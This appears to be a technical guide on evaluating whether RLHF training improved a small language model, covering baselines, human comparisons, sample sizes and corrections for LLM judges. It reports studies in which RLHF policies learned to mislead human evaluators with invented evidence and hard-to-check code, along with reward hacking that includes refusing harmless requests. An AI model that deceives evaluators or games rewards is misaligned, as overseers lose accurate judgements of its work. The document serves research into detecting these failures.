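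The researchers trained two policies for the question-answering task. One used a general reward model based on people's choices between chatbot answers, and the other used a task-specific reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too little human data to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with people's judgements (0.59) almost as closely as those judgements correlated with one another (0.63).

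| Task and reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so the models are compared on the same questions. Wen and colleagues report that PPO trained the question-answering policies to write more consistent arguments and invent more convincing evidence. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the few tests that people tried.

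The approval and error rates make it possible to estimate where the extra approval came from. Let A be the share of answers that people approve, E the share they misjudge and C the share that are correct. People can make a mistake by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one, so the share of all answers that are wrong but approved is

(A + E − C)/2.

If C, the share of answers that are correct, stays the same, the share that are wrong but approved rises by half the sum of the changes in approval and error. In the programming task, it rises by about 14 points, which accounts for the whole gain in approval. With the task-specific reward, it rises by 10.8 points while total approval rises by only 6.0, so the share that are correct and approved must have fallen by 4.8 points. The new arguments made it harder for people to tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than simply making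 them more trusting.

These results are disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. In a longer post, they caution that their own evidence is "not comprehensive".

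Wen and colleagues checked that their findings did not depend on a few careless or gullible judges. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after PPO. But this check cannot reveal faults in how the policies learned. If the critics are right about the bugs, the study may still describe how people reacted to these policies, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading ones. Either way, it shouldn't serve as an estimate for small models, since a much weaker model might be unable to write such persuasive arguments.

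### Preference, usefulness and correctness

The dispute leaves untouched a more basic point, which follows from the Bradley–Terry model itself. A reward model learns to predict choices, including mistaken ones. Suppose that one answer is correct but plainly written, another is wrong but persuasive, and 60% of hurried annotators choose the wrong one. The reward model that fits these choices best gives the wrong answer a lead of

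log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points.

Human evaluation can show that a reward model fails to predict people's choices, but it can't reveal mistakes that the judges share with the people who supplied the training data. If annotators mistakenly prefer a persuasive answer, a policy trained on the score would learn to write that kind of answer, and the same annotators would judge that it had improved. Collecting more comparisons from them would only measure their preference more precisely.

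Of the three qualities, a reward model can therefore track preference most directly, but how well it does so depends on whose preferences it learned. An earlier project had produced summaries that its annotators rated highly but its researchers considered fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues gave their annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback, and kept checking that annotators and researchers agreed.

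Usefulness depends on what the person asking wanted to do, which an outside judge may have to guess. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their annotators had not written most of the prompts and could have misread what the users intended. Votes on Stack Overflow are a closer measure of usefulness because they come from people with an interest in the problem, but they also reflect the answer's age and the question's popularity. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk meant their adjustment to reduce these effects. Even a perfect prediction of votes would not show whether an answer had solved the asker's problem.

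A reward model can track correctness when annotators can see mistakes and take them into account. Summaries are a favourable case because a judge can check a short summary against the post. Stiennon and colleagues made some summaries false but still fluent by swapping the roles of the people in them. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time. When annotators made small edits to improve summaries, the reward model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. These results are encouraging for a small reward model, but they cover deliberate changes to existing summaries, not the errors that a policy might learn to make under PPO.

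Judges have more trouble tracking correctness when checking it takes expert knowledge or more time than they have. Their preferences can then even conflict with test results. Annotators preferred Zheng and colleagues' Chinese policy to its SFT model, but the policy scored lower on a multiple-choice exam covering 52 subjects. Ouyang and colleagues saw similar losses on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Both groups reduced the losses by mixing ordinary training text into PPO, and in Ouyang and colleagues' study this did not greatly change annotators' preferences.

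People can also miss a real improvement. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded their policies directly for correct answers and programs. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. For question answering, they suggest that the policy had learned to choose the right answer without learning to explain it, so the evaluators often said they were unsure.

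## What evidence would establish a gain in a small model?

Suppose a small project wants to show that RLHF improved its model, meaning that people prefer the policy's answers to the SFT model's on new prompts. Usefulness and correctness would need separate tests, such as questions with known answers. A higher reward score can have several causes other than a gain in human preference, and the project can rule out many of them before collecting human judgments.

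### Checks that need no human judges

A gain on held-out prompts shows that the policy improved on more than the prompts it trained on. The project should also measure the gain on different prompts from the ones it used to choose a checkpoint, because the highest score among twenty checkpoints is partly due to luck.

Training with several seeds guards against mistaking one lucky run for a gain. Four or five seeds are enough to reveal large differences between runs. Computing the difference between the compared models on each prompt keeps variation between prompts from obscuring the result.

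Scoring the policy's outputs with a second reward model tests whether the policy has exploited errors peculiar to the one it was trained against. The second model should be built on a different pretrained model and trained on different people's preferences, because two models fitted to the same comparisons can make the same mistakes. Public reward models make this check easy. If the score rises only on the reward model used in training, the gain probably depends on that model's quirks.

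Each score should appear alongside the KL divergence, which can indicate overoptimization, and the average answer length, which shows whether answers need to be compared at equal length.

The evaluation should also run separately from the training code. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL, a widely used library for reinforcement learning on language models. The code used an average over the whole answer in a calculation that should have treated each token separately. The updates were wrong, but the training loss fell normally and the policy appeared to improve. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a published specification. A separate evaluation would have tested whether the policy was any better, though it might not have revealed the bug.

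### Three baselines

The SFT model is the minimum baseline. Comparing the RLHF model with the pretrained model would also count the gain from SFT, which was most of the total gain in both the OPT-350M and the GPT-Neo experiments. The SFT and RLHF models need the same length limit and sampling settings. An additional comparison with the SFT model sampled at a lower temperature would also be useful, because a lower temperature favours the model's more probable answers and PPO can have a similar effect.

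Comparing the PPO model with an SFT model trained for longer would test whether the extra training alone explains the gain. The project could continue SFT for about as much computing time as PPO used and keep the best checkpoint. Extra training is a serious alternative explanation because Ouyang and colleagues found that more passes through the example answers raised both reward scores and people's ratings.

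Best-of-n sampling from the SFT model tests whether the policy needed reinforcement learning to benefit from the reward model. Its success by the reward model's own standard is easy to predict. Take n answers from the SFT model and one more for comparison. Each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score, so the best of the n beats the extra answer with probability

n/(n + 1).

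Keeping the better of two answers wins 67% of the time, and keeping the best of four wins 80%. In Haque and colleagues' fifteen PPO runs, the highest calculated win rate was 60%. Their formula pulls results towards 50%, so the comparison is rough, but PPO may have raised the win rate less than sampling two answers and keeping the better one would.

People may not prefer the answers that the reward model scores highest, so a full test would also have them compare the policy with best-of-n sampling. A policy that only matches best-of-four sampling still saves computing time because it generates one answer instead of four, though the saving may be small for a model with 100 million parameters.

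If the project can run only one human comparison, the best baseline is the strongest SFT checkpoint from any run, including the longer one. If raters prefer the RLHF policy to that checkpoint, this would show both that the policy improved on SFT and that more SFT would not have done as well.

### Asking people

The human test is a blind pairwise comparison on held-out prompts. Hiding the models' names keeps the judges' expectations from influencing their choices, and randomizing the order of the answers keeps any tendency to choose the first one from favouring either model. The answers should be ordinary samples, not hand-picked ones.

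Comparisons on different prompts are more informative than repeated comparisons on the same prompt. If three comparisons share a prompt and their outcomes correlate at 0.3, they give as much information as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.3), or about 1.9, independent comparisons.

Judges should be able to declare a tie, since forcing them to choose between equally good answers adds random choices to the data. But the rule for counting ties can greatly change the reported win rate. On harmlessness, Zheng and colleagues reported 62% wins, 5% losses and the rest ties, which is a win rate of 93% without the ties and 79% if each tie counts as half a win. The project should choose one rule in advance and publish the numbers of wins, losses and ties.

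To measure agreement, two people can judge the same 100 or so pairs independently. With two equally common choices, they would agree half the time by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement of 73%, typical of the summarization and instruction-following studies, gives a kappa of only 0.46.

Low agreement may reflect real differences in taste or careless judging. Random mistakes pull the win rate towards 50%. If judges reverse a share e of their choices by mistake, a true win rate w appears as

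0.5 + (1 − 2e)(w − 0.5).

If judges make mistakes in 20% of comparisons, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%. Clearer instructions can reduce careless mistakes, but if people want different things, the project needs a larger and more representative group of judges.

### How many comparisons?

The number of comparisons depends mainly on the size of the gain. Researchers often use a two-sided test at the 5% level and aim for 80% power, which means that the test detects a real difference four times out of five. For a true win rate p, this requires about

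n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

independent comparisons without ties.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. At one minute each, 780 comparisons take 13 hours, which several volunteers could share. If 20% of comparisons end in ties and the analysis leaves them out, the project needs about 980 prompts to get 780 comparisons with a winner. Judging mistakes increase the number more. If they reduce a true win rate of 60% to an apparent 56%, the project needs about 540 comparisons instead of 190.

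A project with 200 comparisons can therefore expect to detect a 60% win rate, but would often miss one of 55%.

The evaluation can cover several seeds without requiring more comparisons. With four training runs, each policy could answer a quarter of the 780 prompts. Each run's win rate would then have a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so only large differences between runs would be detectable.

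### Combining a few human labels with many scores

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels to correct an automatic scorer. The scorer predicts which answer people would prefer on many prompts, and people judge a random sample of prompts from the same set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimate of the human win rate as

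average of f on n unlabelled prompts − average of (f − y) on m labelled prompts,

where f is 1 if the scorer prefers the policy's answer and 0 otherwise, and y is the same for the human judge. The first average is the scorer's estimate, and the second is its average error.

For example, suppose a project has 2,000 prompts and people judge 200 of them. On the other 1,800, the scorer prefers the policy 66% of the time. On the 200 labelled prompts, the scorer prefers it 65% of the time and people 56%. The scorer's win rate is therefore 9 points too high, and the corrected estimate is

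66% − (65% − 56%) = 57%.

This estimate is unbiased however poor the scorer is. If the true win rate is θ when people judge and p when the scorer judges, the first average has an expected value of p and the second has an expected value of p − θ, so subtracting the second from the first gives θ on average. The scorer could even be the reward model used in training, although it would be less useful if the policy had learned to exploit its errors.

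A poor scorer makes the estimate less precise. Chen and colleagues' variance formula can be written as

p(1 − p)/n + [d − (p − θ)²]/m,

where d is the share of prompts on which the scorer and people disagree. More disagreement gives a larger variance. They also describe a tuned version, PPI++, which relies less on the scorer when its verdicts have little relation to people's. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the example above, with θ at 57% and p at 66%.

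| Scorer's agreement with people | Human labels alone | PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | ±6.9 points | ±5.7 | ±5.1 |
| 75% | ±6.9 points | ±7.2 | ±6.1 |
| 52% (unrelated to people's choices) | ±6.9 points | ±9.7 | ±6.9 |

The uncorrected score would look much more precise, at 66% ± 2.2 points, but this interval does not contain the true 57%. When the scorer agrees with people 75% of the time, ordinary PPI is slightly less precise than ignoring the scorer, so the tuned version is the better default.

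Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, offers a planning formula for the value of the scores. If N is the total number of prompts and ρ is the correlation between the scorer's verdicts and people's, then m human labels are worth about

m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

labels used alone. He recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a scorer with less than 0.2 not worth the trouble. With 2,000 prompts and a ρ² of 0.4, about 120 labels do the work of 190, and about 560 do the work of 780.

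Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, with a minimum of 15, for the correction to work reliably. With 1,000 prompts and a ρ² of 0.4, 30 labels with the correction are about as informative as 49 without it, which is enough to detect a win rate of 70% but not one of 60%.

The correction works only if researchers choose the labelled prompts at random and don't use those labels to adjust the scorer. The scorer's error on unusually easy or interesting prompts may not match its error on the rest, and adjusting the scorer with the labels would make its error look too small.

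The labels must also come from the models under comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested reusing a judge's error rates from one model's answers for another's. On biology questions, two judges distinguished right from wrong answers much better for one model than for the other. A correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction. A PPO study therefore needs labels on the final policy's answers, even if it already has labels on an earlier checkpoint's.

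### Can a language model replace the judges?

Language models are convenient judges, but they often disagree with people. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested them on about 2,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbots' answers. The best judge agreed with people 74% of the time, and the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, agreed 63% of the time. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports 68% agreement for GPT-5.2 on similar data that also included ties.

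These rates are too low to save many human labels. When both answers win about equally often, a judge with an agreement rate of a has a correlation ρ of 2a − 1 with people's choices. An agreement rate of 74% gives a ρ² of about 0.23, and reaching Arawjo's recommended 0.4 takes about 82%. Some of this disagreement arises because people also disagree with one another. Having several people compare the answers to each labelled prompt could therefore make the judge more useful, but would cost more.

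Uncorrected win rates can be badly wrong. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges to estimate human win rates for three pairs of chatbots, repeating the analysis with 1,000 random splits of the data. For three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, the 90% interval from the raw verdicts never contained the human win rate. With only 41 to 49 human labels, the tuned correction gave intervals that contained it close to the intended 90% of the time in every case, but those intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide from end to end.

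Even a judge that agrees well with people needs this correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still led to a false positive about 37% of the time when its scores went into a significance test uncorrected. A small but consistent bias towards one model can cause this, because a large sample makes the resulting difference statistically significant.

Some biases are easy to test for. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) measured position bias by swapping the two answers, and found that most judges favoured the first. Yang and colleagues found that the bias persists in newer models. On LLMBar, a deliberately difficult test, swapping the order changed 32% of the smallest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of those from four releases of the larger MiniMax model. A project should therefore show the judge each pair in both orders and treat a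 changed verdict as a tie. Yang and colleagues also measured bias towards padded answers, which fell from 0.55 for the smallest judge to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

Length is harder to correct for, because longer answers are sometimes better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a length correction on news summaries that people had rated. People tended to rate longer summaries higher, and the correction reduced the judge's success rate at finding the best ones from 0.52 to 0.43. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) adds that removing a judge's biases can turn moderate differences in quality into ties. With PPI, researchers don't have to decide in advance how much length should count, because they measure the judge's overall error against people's choices.

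Judges may also share errors with the reward model. Many public preference datasets contain a language model's choices instead of people's. GPT-4 ranked the answers in one of them, Nectar, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that these rankings favour longer answers. A reward model trained on Nectar could learn this preference, the policy could learn to write longer answers, and GPT-4 as the judge could then prefer them.

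Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found a related bias in which judges favoured models trained on text written by the judge itself or a related model. Their experiments don't directly test policies trained against a reward model, but the same problem could arise when one family of models supplies both the preferences and the final verdicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in tests with known answers, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same family, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake. Small policies are usually weaker than their judges, so this bias is likely to affect them.

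Adding verdicts or judges helps less when they share the same errors. Yang and colleagues took a majority vote of five verdicts from their smallest judge on LLMBar, but accuracy rose only from 46% to 48% because the judge kept making the same mistakes. Combining different judges also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. A project that uses a language model judge should choose one unrelated to the source of its training preferences and still collect human labels.

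### Auditing the answers whose score rose

An average gain can hide many answers that got worse. Yao, Wang and colleagues propose an audit to find them in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026). They trained models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images, including some the models should refuse. The rewards came mainly from fixed rules, so this was not RLHF, but the audit works with any reward.

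Their newly rewarded failure rate is

P(policy's answer fails | r(policy's answer) > r(SFT model's answer)).

One useful measure is the failure rate among answers whose reward-model score rose. An answer fails if, for example, it ignores the question or refuses a harmless request. If this rate is higher than the failure rate among all the policy's answers, the score increases went disproportionately to bad answers.

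One 2-billion-parameter model was trained with a reward that depended mainly on whether it answered or refused. Overall, 42.6% of its answers failed, and the failure rate was higher among answers whose score had risen. With a better reward that also compared answers with a reference, the same model's average quality rose by 0.21 on a ten-point scale, but 40% of its answers were worse than the SFT model's.

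Yao and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter language model to identify failures, so their rates include that judge's errors. Their measure also doesn't account for whether the SFT model's answer had failed too. A newly rewarded failure may therefore have already been present in the SFT model, so a high rate doesn't by itself show that reinforcement learning caused the failures.

A small project can fix both problems by having people compare the two answers blind. It could draw 100 random prompts on which the score rose and 100 on which it didn't, then count how often people think the policy's answer is worse in each group. If the score tracks people's preferences, this should happen less often where the score rose.

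Suppose that people find 30 worse answers in the first group and 20 in the second. This would be a warning sign, but the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the project would need more labels to confirm it. If the score rose on 60% of all prompts, the estimated share of worse answers overall would be

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% = 26%.

Evaluators should also read the answers whose scores increased the most, because any trick the model has learned for raising its score is likely to be most visible there. These answers should stay out of the calculation because they are not a random sample.

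### Matching claims to evidence

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Higher mean reward on training prompts | Training raised the reward model's score on those prompts. |
| Higher mean reward on held-out prompts, from one run | This policy outscores its SFT model on new prompts of the same kind. |
| The same result across several seeds | The training recipe tends to raise this reward model's score. |
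| Narrower spread of rewards | The scores vary less. |
| Larger share above a cut-off that people's judgements support for both models | The policy writes more answers that people would accept. |
| Higher score from a separate scorer fitted to other data, with KL and length reported | The gain is not peculiar to the reward model used in training. |
| Higher score from that scorer than longer SFT and best-of-n | By that scorer's standard, reinforcement learning achieved more than these simpler methods. |
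| Uncorrected win rate from a language model judge | That judge prefers the policy's answers. |
| Win rate corrected with random human labels, or a blind human comparison | People like these judges prefer this policy's answers on prompts of this kind. |
| Human preference over the strongest SFT checkpoint, across several seeds | The RLHF recipe improves answers, in people's opinion, beyond what more SFT achieves. |
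| Blind audit of answers whose score rose | Score increases do, or do not, tend to go to answers that people find better. |
| More correct answers on questions with known solutions | The policy is more accurate on questions of that kind. |
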